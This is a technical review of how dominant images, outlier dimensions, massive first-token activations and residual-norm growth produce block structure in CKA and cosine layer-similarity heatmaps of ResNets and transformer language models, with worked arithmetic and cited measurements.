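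Colour alone is enough to produce the large activations. In the network whose dominant images had blue backgrounds, a solid blue image produced even larger activations than the photograph it came from, while a solid white image produced much smaller ones. The network whose dominant images had white backgrounds showed the opposite pattern. Solid green did not strongly activate either network. In a network trained on Patch Camelyon, a plain pink image had a similar effect from about layer 200 onwards, where that network's block was.

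Independent work on training dynamics also found that background colour is a strong signal in CIFAR-10. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, fed a sky-coloured rectangle to a ResNet-18 throughout its training. The norm of the rectangle's features grew rapidly at first and then slowly declined. They argue that because bright blue backgrounds appear most often behind planes, a network that cannot yet tell planes from birds can reduce its errors quickly by amplifying blue. They did not study heatmaps or blocks, but their account plausibly explains why a network would give such a simple feature so much weight.

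### Removing the dominant images

If a few images create the block, it should vanish when those images are left out of the measurement. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three ResNet-164 networks trained from different seeds. They ranked the test images by their position along the first principal component of layer 300, removed the highest-ranking ones and redrew the heatmaps without changing the networks' weights.

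Excluding the top 10% of images eliminated the block in all three networks and greatly reduced the first component's share of the variance. In one network, it was enough to exclude the top 1%, or about 100 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

This result partly repeats the earlier one, because removing the images that lie furthest along a component is another way of shrinking it. The new finding is that only a few images are involved. The researchers chose these images based on one layer, yet removing them cleared the entire block, so the component at the other layers must have depended on the same images.

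The same network's heatmap can also change with the images used to compute it. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 still showed blocks when the researchers computed the maps on corrupted test images or on CIFAR-100 images, but the maps looked very different on tissue images from Patch Camelyon.

### Do other kernels avoid the problem?

Linear CKA gives large activations extra weight, so one possible remedy is a different kernel. Nguyen and colleagues compared the linear and RBF kernels with a cosine kernel, which compares the directions of activation vectors and ignores their lengths. They tested a small, a wide and a deep network, with RBF kernel widths from 0.2 to 10 times the median distance between images in each layer.

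The choice of kernel made little difference in the small network, which had no block. In the two large networks, the heatmaps varied considerably with the kernel, and the linear kernel gave particularly strong blocks.

The reason is visible in each layer's kernel matrix, the table of scores between pairs of images. Under the linear kernel, the scores between dominant images are much larger than all the others. The cosine kernel removes differences in vector length, but the dominant images' vectors still share a direction that sets them apart, so these images score as similar to one another and different from the rest. Under the RBF kernel, the dominant images are far from every other image, including one another, because their vectors differ in length.

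Every kernel the researchers tried was sensitive to the dominant images. For these networks, removing those images clarified the heatmaps more than changing the kernel did. Without them, no kernel produced large blocks, and the heatmaps from different kernels looked much alike. The researchers removed up to 20% of the images for the wide network, because 14 of the 128 images in a sample batch were dominant, compared with 2 of 128 for the deep network. Removing 10% gave nearly the same result.

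### Blocks form early, but their content changes

Nguyen and colleagues also followed the blocks through 300 epochs (passes through the training data). In a ResNet-110, the first principal component began to explain most of the variance at around step 30. With the usual 128 images per step, the network had processed fewer than 4,000 images by then. The heatmap showed some structure after the first epoch, and its overall shape changed little after epoch 20.

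The representations took much longer to settle. During the first half of training, the layers inside the block differed greatly from the same layers in the finished network, and the dominant images kept changing after the block formed. The researchers traced one image dominant at the end of a ResNet-164's training. Its activation norm and its position along the first component fell to low values at epochs 120 and 240, when the network's representations were also furthest from their final form.

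A block can therefore keep the same outline on the heatmap while what its layers share changes. Two checkpoints (copies of the network saved at different points in training) can have nearly identical blocks that depend on different images. This is a reason not to treat the block's edges as the boundaries of a settled processing step, at least while the network is still training.

Rosenfeld and Risteski's work suggests one reason for the instability. Amplifying blue helps the network classify planes but hurts it on everything else photographed against the sky, so training repeatedly strengthens and weakens the feature. They saw this oscillation in the losses on such pictures. Neither group tested whether the oscillation also changes which images dominate.

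### Training large networks without blocks

Since background colour was often the shared feature, Nguyen and colleagues tried making it less reliable. During training, they randomly dropped colour channels and varied the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the pictures. The blocks became weaker.

A second method acted on the component itself. At every training step, they estimated how much of a layer's variance lay along its first principal component and added a penalty to the training loss when the share exceeded 20%:

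$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{penalty}} = \alpha\,\max\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lVert \tilde{X}\rVert_F^2}-0.2,\;0\right).$$

Here λ is the variation along the first component, $\lVert \tilde{X}\rVert_F^2$ is the layer's total variation, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They chose 20% after looking at networks without blocks and applied the penalty only from the second section onwards, where blocks usually occur.

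The penalty eliminated the blocks without lowering accuracy:

| Training data | Networks tested | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, with penalty | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 5 | 77.8–80.3% | 79.2–81.4% | 0.7–1.4 |
| All of CIFAR-10 | 5 | 94.3–95.8% | 94.4–96.0% | 0.1–0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 74.0–80.5% | 75.1–81.1% | 0.6–1.2 |

The gains on the full CIFAR-10 set are about the same size as the reported uncertainties, but the gains on CIFAR-100 and the reduced dataset are clearer.

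Limiting the first component to 20% of the variance doesn't guarantee that a block will disappear, because a shared component of that size can still produce a high CKA when the rest of the variance is spread thinly across many others. When the block did disappear, either the remaining variance was more concentrated or the layers no longer had the same first component.

Several standard techniques had similar effects. Shake-Shake regularisation, which gives a network parallel branches and mixes their outputs in random proportions during training, eliminated the blocks at every size tested. Transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained on other data, generally weakened the blocks but left them visible in the largest networks. Reducing the batch size from 128 to 16 images had the same effect, most strongly in deep networks. The 2022 study gives before-and-after accuracies only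 for the penalty, so the other techniques' effect on accuracy is harder to judge.

The penalty, transfer learning and Shake-Shake also made networks from different seeds more similar. One would expect this if differences in their dominant components had been hiding other similarities, although these methods also change what the networks learn.

Nguyen and colleagues were careful not to claim that blocks harm performance. An intervention aimed at the block may have other effects that could explain the gains. It is safer to conclude that good accuracy doesn't require a block. Davari and colleagues' retraining experiment supports this conclusion, since it removed block-like patterns from wide ResNets with little loss of accuracy.

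### Is the block an artifact?

The large activations behind these blocks and the background colour of the pictures are both real, so the blocks are not estimation errors. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues said the blocks reflect meaningful dataset statistics.

The heatmap here mostly reflects how the layers separate a small group of images from the rest, even though it appears to describe how they treat the whole test set. There was no block for the 90% of images that remained in the ResNet-164 test. The original map therefore doesn't show that those layers leave the representation of a typical image nearly unchanged.

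The probe and deletion results complicate this conclusion because they measure test accuracy on all the images, of which dominant images are a small minority. Together, the two studies suggest that the layers inside a block do change the arrangement of ordinary images, but in ways that do little to separate the classes. The block may therefore coincide with a real change in what the layers contribute, even though the bright square does not measure that change. Training and testing probes without the dominant images would check this more directly.

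Dominant datapoints may not cause every block in an image network. Masarczyk and colleagues found a run of similar later layers in a fully connected network with 12 hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10. In those layers, the number of directions with appreciable variance fell to roughly the number of classes. In VGG-19, they saw representations of images from the same class draw together while the classes moved apart. This suggests that the later layers share a compact arrangement of the classes, which would involve all the images rather than a few. They did not test whether removing any dominant datapoints changed the CKA map, so it is unknown how much such datapoints contributed.

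The two block studies are also limited in scope. Their heatmaps come from large networks trained on relatively small datasets. Nguyen and colleagues defended this choice by pointing to fields such as medical imaging, where data is expensive. They did not examine language models, but they named language processing, with its much larger and more varied datasets, as a setting for further study. They also left open what dominant datapoints would look like outside vision.

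## Do outlier dimensions and first tokens create blocks in transformers?

Two kinds of extreme activation in transformers could produce a block. An outlier dimension has large values at most tokens, so it occupies one column of the representation matrix. A massive activation is a huge value at a few tokens, usually including the first one in the text, so it gives a few rows extremely large norms. These tokens correspond to the dominant images in ResNets.

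A dimension with the same large value at every token inflates cosine similarity but has no effect on CKA. A single token with a very long activation vector can push CKA almost to 1 while hardly changing the average cosine.

### Constant and varying columns

Suppose one coordinate equals 30 for every token at two layers. Each token's other coordinates together have length 10 and are unrelated between the layers. The cosine between a token's two vectors is then about 900 / (900 + 100) = 0.90, although the layers share only one coordinate. CKA centres each coordinate across tokens, which turns the constant coordinate into zeros, so the result depends only on the unrelated coordinates.

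Suppose instead that the coordinate averages zero but varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 10, in the same way at both layers. It then holds half of each layer's variance. If its values are normally distributed, the mean cosine is about 0.34. CKA is about 0.99 when the remaining variance is spread evenly over 100 directions. A varying coordinate therefore raises both measures, and centring doesn't remove this effect.

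A constant offset shared by a set of vectors can hide changes in their similarity. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) measured the average cosine similarity between the patches of an image at every layer of three vision transformers. The raw values were high at most layers. Subtracting the image's mean vector first showed more clearly how similarity changed with depth.

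### One dimension out of 768

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few "rogue dimensions", often between one and three out of 768, dominated the cosine similarity between tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They calculated how much each dimension contributed to the similarity of 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one dimension supplied more than 99% of the average cosine.

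Deleting such a dimension also changed which pairs counted as similar. With one dimension removed from layer 11 of BERT, the cosines computed from the other 767 explained only 4.6% of the variation in the original cosines. In XLNet's last layer, the figure was 2.8%.

The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity affected the models' predictions far less than their share of the cosine would suggest, though often more than ordinary dimensions did. Timkey and van Schijndel set each dimension in the last four layers to zero in turn and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant dimensions changed the predictions very little. The mismatch was smaller in BERT.

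To correct for this, they standardised each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarity then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity in all but the early layers of BERT, and the apparent decline in quality towards the last layers disappeared. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary too much. This matters for heatmaps because CKA subtracts each dimension's mean but does not divide by its standard deviation.

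Researchers can standardise each coordinate before computing CKA, but this has drawbacks. It gives every coordinate the same variance, including those that are mostly noise. It also makes the score depend on the choice of coordinates, so CKA is no longer invariant to rotation. And it barely reduces a large component that is spread thinly over hundreds of coordinates.

### Outlier dimensions in newer models

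The 2021 study is out of date as a description of language models. More recent measurements suggest that outlier dimensions still exist but vary a good deal in importance. The study also compared tokens within a layer, whereas a heatmap compares layers.

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) centred the activations and measured how much of the variance individual dimensions held. The largest held about 9% on average (1% to 17% across models), and the top five together held about 19%. If layers shared only a 9% component, and the rest of their variance was spread over 100 directions, their CKA would be about 0.5. That would brighten a region of the heatmap but not produce a square with corners near 1.

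*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tested how rogue dimensions affect a prediction of each model's internal states. Pinning those dimensions raised the centred cosine between the predicted and actual last layer from 0.70 to 0.82 for Gemma-2 and from 0.72 to 0.82 for Qwen-3-14B. It lowered the cosine slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.72 to 0.71, and for Llama-3.2-3B, from 0.60 to 0.58. So a few coordinates can still shift a similarity score by about 0.1 in some current models but barely change it in others.

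Researchers also disagree about whether these dimensions are useless. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) argues that they help models favour frequent tokens.

Timkey and van Schijndel also found that their rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to whatever token came first in the input, which turned out to matter more for blocks. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between first tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens elsewhere. A few such tokens accounted for much of the variance in these dimensions.

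### Where massive activations appear and disappear

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted an activation value as massive if it exceeded 100 and was at least around 1,000 times the median in its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. Massive values occurred in only two of the model's dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

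They found the same pattern in many other models, though the affected tokens differed. LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2 have massive activations at the first token only. Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B also have them at punctuation marks and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of".

Massive activations are distinct from outlier dimensions. Sun and colleagues used an established definition of outlier dimensions, which requires large values at many tokens, and found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these dimensions had massive activations.

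The values appear suddenly, at layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, they stay nearly constant until layer 30 and fade in the last layers. They also barely depend on the input. Over 100 texts, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the jump in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. In each transformer layer, a normalisation step multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight before a feed-forward network processes each token separately. At layer 7, the first token's activity falls mainly on coordinates with large weights, so the normalisation step scales it up relative to the other tokens. The feed-forward network then amplifies it further, to hundreds of times its earlier size. Later layers add little to the residual stream by comparison, so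 the first token's vector keeps nearly the same length and direction through many of them.

Qwen3-4B has no special marker at the start of its input, so it has to produce this vector from whatever word comes first. Shi and colleagues found that the vector was almost the same for texts from different tasks.

### Attention sinks and compression valleys

Attention sinks and compression valleys occur alongside massive activations. Attention is how a token gathers information from the tokens before it, and an attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention although it carries little meaning. A compression valley is a run of middle layers whose representations seem to use only a few directions.

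In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) linked both phenomena to the first token. They ran six models on 7,500 school mathematics problems. At each layer, they recorded the norm of the beginning-of-sequence marker (the special token that opens the input in many models), the share of attention heads that use it as a sink, and the entropy of the representation. This entropy measures how evenly the representation's squared size is spread over its directions, and it is zero when everything lies along one line.

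When the marker's norm jumped, entropy collapsed and the sinks appeared. The correlation between layer-to-layer changes in norm and entropy averaged −0.9, and for norm and sinks it was 0.58. This happened at the same layer for every input, for example layer 5 in Pythia 410M. During training, the pattern emerged by about step 1,000 of 143,000.

The link between norm and entropy is a matter of arithmetic. Let M be the squared norm of the first token and R the sum of the squared norms of all the others. The direction of the first token alone accounts for at least M of the total M + R, so the leading direction's share is at least

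$$\frac{M}{M+R}.$$

Any alignment between the other tokens and the first one only raises the bound. In Pythia 410M, the bound nearly equaled the measured share in the middle layers. The compression there comes almost entirely from one token, and the other tokens may be as varied as before.

An intervention by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues supports the causal claim. In LLaMA3-8B, they removed what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the marker. The marker's norm then stayed within twice that of other tokens, normalised entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. A single removal had only a partial effect in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B because these models build up their massive activations at more than one layer. The single-layer account of Shi and colleagues therefore does not fully describe them.

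The same imbalance develops differently in Gemma 7B, where the marker's norm is large from the start and the other tokens' norms shrink. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) found that entropy dropped to near zero in the middle layers of a standard model, but not in a model with narrower middle layers.

### What one first token does to CKA

If the first token in a 128-token text has 100 times the norm of each of the others, it supplies 100² / (100² + 127), or 98.7%, of the total squared norm. Centring hardly changes this share.

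Suppose that two layers both contain this token and have nothing else in common. In the case that lowers CKA most, the remaining 1.3% lies along a single direction in each layer, and

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{0.987^2}{0.987^2 + 0.013^2} \approx 0.9998.$$

Without that one token's row, debiased CKA would be near zero. Any run of layers that carries the token forms a square in the heatmap with no visible variation.

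The first token barely changes the mean cosine. If it has a cosine of 1.00 between the two layers and the other 127 tokens have 0.30, the average is 0.305. So if a block is bright under CKA but absent from a mean-cosine map of the same tokens, a few rows with large norms may be causing it.

Adding more texts doesn't dilute the effect, because each text brings its own first token with nearly the same vector. Longer texts do. If r is the ratio of the first token's norm to an ordinary token's and T is the number of tokens per text, the first tokens hold a share of roughly r² / (r² + T):

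| Tokens per text | r = 10 | r = 30 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 44% | 88% | 99% |
| 1,024 | 9% | 47% | 91% |
| 4,096 | 2% | 18% | 71% |

The first token's norm can realistically be 100 times that of an ordinary token. In LLaMA2-7B, two massive values give the first token a norm of about 3,000, while an ordinary token with several thousand coordinates near the median size of 0.2 would have a norm in the tens at most.

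The outcome also depends on what the researchers use as rows:

| Rows of the representation | Direct effect of first tokens on CKA |
|---|---|
| Every token of each text | One huge row per text, which can dominate the score |
| Mean over each text's tokens, equal lengths | Nearly the same offset in every row, which centring removes |
| Mean over each text's tokens, varying lengths | An offset that shrinks with length, so CKA mostly compares text lengths |
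| Last token of each text | None, unless that token is massive too |
| First token of each text | Nearly identical rows, with little left after centring |

*Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) encountered the last case with RoBERTa and similar models. The paper used each text's opening marker as that text's row. At the input, the marker has the same vector in every text, so centring reduced every row to zero, and the first layer appeared to have no similarity to its own input. Including that layer in fine-tuning or leaving it out changed average performance by less than 0.2 percentage points.

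### Where the edges should fall

If first tokens create a block, its edges should follow the massive activation. The opening edge should be sharp, because the first token is an ordinary row just before the jump and outweighs everything else just after it. By the limit Davari and colleagues derived for one outlier, the CKA between those two layers would be only about 0.06 for 128 tokens and an effective dimension of 50. The dark cells should therefore end at layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B, layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B, and layer 7 in Qwen3-4B.

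The block's closing edge should be softer than its opening edge. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that the ratio r of the marker's norm to that of the other tokens falls from over 1,000 to below 10 towards the end of the network, mostly because the other tokens' average norm starts to rise at 40–60% of the depth. The first tokens' share drops to one half when r equals the square root of the text length T, which is about 11 for 128 tokens and 64 for 4,096. The block should therefore end earlier in the same network when the texts are longer. Comparing heatmaps for short and long texts would test this without changing the weights.

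Automatic methods for finding boundaries have the same problem. *Surfing the Activation Wave* computes its boundary score from the tokens of a sequence, so if the first token is included, the score should peak highest where that token's norm jumps.

### What the existing evidence shows

No published study appears to have computed a language model's CKA heatmap both with and without its first tokens. The evidence is indirect.

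*OrthoRank* (Shin, Oh and Oh, 2025) measured the cosine similarity between a token's normalised activations at every pair of layers, for the first token and the token at position 50. In Mistral-7B, the first token produced a solid block from just after layer 2 to the end, with values close to 1. In Llama-2-13B, the layers after layer 4 formed several groups, with values near 1 within each group and about 0.8 between groups. The token at position 50 produced a diagonal band in both models. Its similarity to the last layer was low just after layer 2 in Mistral-7B and just after layer 4 in Llama-2-13B.

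The maps match the prediction, with a block in the row that would dominate CKA and a band in an ordinary row. But they use cosine similarity, and Shin and colleagues normalised the activations first, which removes the differences in norm that give the first token its weight. The maps also show only one ordinary position.

A second piece of evidence is that blocks and massive activations cover similar depths in separate studies. In *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) drew CKA maps of LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They found that the middle layers formed blocks, while the first two layers and the last one stood apart. They took this as evidence of redundancy and merged layers accordingly. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activation spans almost exactly the same range as these middle layers. The match is looser for LLaMA3-8B,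 where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found massive activations in nearly all layers, so a block caused by them should start almost immediately. The first and last layers might stand apart anyway, because in any language model they have the special jobs of reading in words and preparing predictions.

Studies disagree about which models have dominant rows. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30–40 in LLaMA3-8B. In models with large mid-network values, one or two principal components accounted for 50–90% of the variance in those layers, while reaching that share took hundreds in models without such values. The LLaMA3-8B figure conflicts with the results of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. Different choices of tokens could explain this, since a sample without the opening marker would miss that token's massive values.

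### A study that had to drop position 0

In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared models by representing each word or concept as the average over its tokens. In models that process text from left to right, nearly every pair, including random pairs, had a cosine of about 1.000. He traced this to a single early token and excluded position 0 from the averages.

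In an input of ten tokens, a first token with 100 times the ordinary norm adds a vector 10 times the ordinary norm to the average. The other nine tokens together add at most 0.9 times the ordinary norm, so every average points in almost the same direction.

Even with position 0 dropped, CKA scored trained models as less similar than untrained ones. Between the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, it was 0.013–0.015 for the trained models and 0.81–0.82 for untrained copies with random weights. A measure based only on whether the same items are each other's nearest neighbours gave the expected order, with 0.18–0.30 for the trained models and 0.05–0.06 for the untrained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to a few dimensions with very large values, though he did not test this by removing them. If he is right, the long vector at position 0 first made everything look alike,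 and after it was dropped, the large dimensions made trained models look unrelated. His comparisons show that these outliers can distort similarity measures, but because they are between models, they don't show how often outliers create blocks.

### How to leave the first token out

The safe method is to run the model on the full text and delete the first token's row before computing CKA. Removing the opening marker from the input instead would change what the network computes.

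The effect of leaving out the start-of-sequence marker varies by model. *House of Cards* (2024) shows that in Llama-2-7B, massive activations then appear at the first ordinary token, so position matters more than identity in that model. In Gemma-7B and Gemma-2, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found no massive activations without the marker, but the models' predictions got worse.

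Deleting position 0 may not be enough either. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop also has massive activations. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens in DeepSeek-14B that have ordinary norms until layer 22, where the feed-forward network turns them towards the first token's direction. Such tokens could add a block edge in the middle of a heatmap. It is more reliable to check norms at every layer and drop a token from all layers if its norm is extreme at any of them, since CKA needs the same tokens throughout.

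Standardising the dimensions also helps with long rows. If one of 128 tokens has a value of 2,500 in some dimension and the other tokens are near zero there, its standardised value is about 11, and that dimension counts no more than any other. This works only if the token's values in the other dimensions are ordinary.

Neither correction removes the sink's influence on the other tokens. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) analyses the output of the attention step, whose Gram matrix is approximately a sum of one term per token:

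$$\sum_j a_j a_j^{\top},$$

where $a_j$ lists how much attention each token pays to token j. A sink has a large $a_j$, so it can become a dominant component across all rows. Two things limit this in a CKA map. If all tokens attend to the sink equally, $a_j$ is constant and centring removes it. The formula also assumes that all tokens pass on vectors of similar size, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe sinks as passing on almost nothing.

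### Could the edges mark a real event?

LLaMA2-7B depends on its massive activations, but only as constants that contain no information about the particular text. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero, the model's average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy unchanged.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that attention sinks keep tokens from mixing too much. A head with nothing useful to add can attend to the first token instead of mixing in information from the others. When a model was always trained with an opening marker, removing the marker at test time reduced the paper's sink measure from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

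A block edge at the layer where the massive activation appears can coincide with a change that affects every token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured how widely attention heads spread their attention, and the score dropped from 0.70–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 within the first few layers. On this basis, they propose three phases, with boundaries where the massive activation arises and fades: mixing in roughly the first 20% of the layers, compression up to 85%, and refinement after that.

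This is a reasonable defence of the block's edges, but not of its uniform interior. In sufficiently large models, multiple-choice accuracy measured at intermediate layers stayed flat until 40–60% of the depth, then rose steeply, starting inside the compression phase. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues decided against treating this rise as a separate phase because massive activations don't change there. For the same reason, a CKA map dominated by the first token would not show the rise. It would show one uniform square even though what the layers contribute changes within it.

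*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that a different arrangement of normalisation steps can suppress massive activations while attention sinks remain. Two models could therefore handle attention in much the same way, but only the one with massive activations would show the bright square they produce in the heatmap.

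## Can growing activation norms produce blocks?

Massive activations affect only a few tokens, but in most transformers the activation vectors of ordinary tokens also grow with depth. This growth alone can't produce a block, because neither CKA nor cosine similarity changes when a layer multiplies every vector by the same number.

Growing norms matter because each layer adds an update to the residual stream, and an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. Once the stream's norm is large, neighbouring layers look similar even if each one adds something new. How similar they look depends on each update's direction and its size relative to the stream.

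### How updates accumulate

Let $h_l$ be one token's vector in the residual stream after layer l, and let $u_l$ be the update that layer adds, so that $h_l = h_{l-1} + u_l$. Suppose that every update is orthogonal (at right angles) to everything before it. For any later layer m, $h_m$ is then $h_l$ plus a vector orthogonal to it. The dot product of the two is $\lVert h_l\rVert^2$, so

$$\cos(h_l, h_m) = \frac{\lVert h_l\rVert}{\lVert h_m\rVert}.$$

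Under this assumption, the norms alone determine the whole cosine heatmap.

If all updates have the same size and the token's initial embedding is negligible, the norm grows as the square root of the number of layers. The cosine similarity between layers l and m is then $\sqrt{l/m}$. This gives 0.71 for layers 5 and 10 but 0.91 for layers 25 and 30. The lower right of the heatmap looks like a late block, although no layer is special.

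If the norm instead grows by a constant percentage, so that each layer multiplies it by g, the similarity is $g^{-(m-l)}$. It depends only on how far apart the layers are, which gives an even diagonal band. This growth requires later layers to write larger and larger updates.

An edge appears where the growth rate changes. The last column below shows a network whose norm grows by 15% per layer up to layer 20 and by 2% per layer afterwards.

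| Layers compared | Equal-size updates | 4.5% growth per layer | 15% growth, then 2% from layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 25 and 30 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 20 and 30 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Layers 20 and 30 have a similarity of 0.82 both with equal-size updates and after the slowdown. The maps differ to the left of layer 20, where similarity fades gradually with equal-size updates but drops sharply when the growth rate changes. A single large update also makes an edge. If one layer triples the norm, every similarity between a layer before it and a layer after it falls to a third, while similarities between layers on the same side don't change.

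### When CKA follows the same patterns

CKA compares centred Gram matrices, so it needs a different version of the assumption. Each update must be uncorrelated, across examples, with all earlier ones. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, show that if the updates also have the same covariance at every layer, the CKA between layers l and m is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{l}{m}.$$

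CKA here is the square of the cosine value, so layers 5 and 10 score 0.50 and layers 25 and 30 score 0.83. With constant percentage growth and the same covariance up to scale, CKA is again the square of the cosine, and the band is narrower. If each layer instead writes to its own separate set of directions, and all these sets are alike in size and shape, CKA equals $\sqrt{l/m}$, the same as the cosine.

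Like a constant outlier dimension, a layer that writes the same vector to every token changes the cosine heatmap but not the CKA heatmap.

### How fast real models grow

Most current language models use pre-normalisation. Before each attention or feed-forward step, the network rescales a copy of the stream to a standard length. The step takes this copy as input and adds its output to the original, unscaled stream.

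Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, explain why this arrangement starts out close to the equal-size case. Before training, every step reads an input of standard length, so all outputs have the same expected size. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but most models use weight decay, which penalizes large weights. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes the same argument and concludes that late layers are weak because the architecture adds updates to a growing stream.

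Trained networks compensate to some extent. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) notes that after L independent updates of length 1, a layer needs an output of length about √L to overwrite the stream. It reports that outputs grow with depth, probably through the learned gain in the normalisation step. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that the stream's variance grew substantially with depth, while that of the attention and feed-forward outputs grew only moderately. That would put its models between equal-size updates and constant percentage growth.

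GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, is the clearest example of constant percentage growth. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found that its residual stream norm grew about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or roughly fivefold overall. Most of the other models they examined also had long phases of exponential growth. In the smallest GPT-2 models, the norm grew faster than exponentially, and in some EleutherAI models it fell across some layers.

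Their favoured explanation is that a layer can't easily erase old content, because it receives only a rescaled copy of the stream and would need the stream's true length to cancel anything. It is easier for the layer to write new content that is slightly larger than the old.

If updates in GPT2-XL were orthogonal to the stream, each would need to be about 30% as long as the stream to make it grow by 4.5%. Heimersheim and Turner found that adding the outputs as if they were uncorrelated with the stream produced far less growth than observed, so the updates must point partly along the stream. An update that does so turns the stream less than an orthogonal update that produces the same growth. The similarity between layers five apart should therefore be higher than the 0.80 in the table, but the even growth still suggests a band rather than blocks.

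Llama 3.1 looks more like a case of changing growth rate. In the 70B model, Csordás and colleagues measured the length of each layer's update relative to the residual stream on ten school mathematics problems. The ratio was steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The updates also changed direction near the middle, from pointing partly against the stream in much of the first half to pointing partly along it. Both changes make the second half look more uniform, so a cosine heatmap should have one edge near the middle and another close to the end. The 8B and 405B versions showed a similar drop in relative update size, but the later layers' contributions were steadier in the Qwen 3 models.

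### Even turns, and why depth makes maps brighter

Growth along the stream's existing direction does not change a cosine heatmap, so the angle between neighbouring layers is a better guide than the norm. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured this angle for individual tokens in the Pythia models. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turned the stream by nearly 90 degrees. The middle layers turned it by small and similar amounts, which the researchers approximated as 0.45 radians, or 26 degrees. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. The rest hardly turned in the middle layers, and the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of their documents.

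Norms changed little in the middle layers of Pythia-410M. If a vector turns by 26 degrees and keeps its length, the update must point partly against the vector, so these layers remove some old content as they add new content. An even band therefore doesn't require growing norms. The large turns at both ends would make the first and last layers stand apart from the middle, which some authors have read as a stage boundary.

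Across Pythia models of different depths, Liu and colleagues found that the average turn was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. A deeper network's heatmap could therefore be brighter at the same relative distance, even if the network were organised no differently. If each turn goes in a new direction, so that similarities multiply from layer to layer, two middle layers half the network apart would have a cosine of 0.28 in a 24-layer network with turns of 0.45 radians, and 0.54 in a 48-layer network with turns half as large.

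Gahtan and colleagues also found smaller relative updates in deeper models. The table compares their measurements with the average relative update that orthogonal updates of equal size would give, which is the mean of $1/\sqrt{l}$ over all layers.

| Model | Layers | Measured update size relative to stream | Equal-size updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
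| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The figures are close, but they are averages over layers. A network with the same relative update at every layer could have the same average and show an even band in its heatmap instead of a late block.

### Accumulation doesn't account for all the brightness

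Gahtan and colleagues summarised the CKA heatmaps of sixteen language models with a score they call effective depth, which works out to 1 divided by the average of all the cells in the map, including the diagonal. In a deep network whose layers add uncorrelated updates of equal size, that average is about 0.5. Fifteen of the sixteen models had a higher average.

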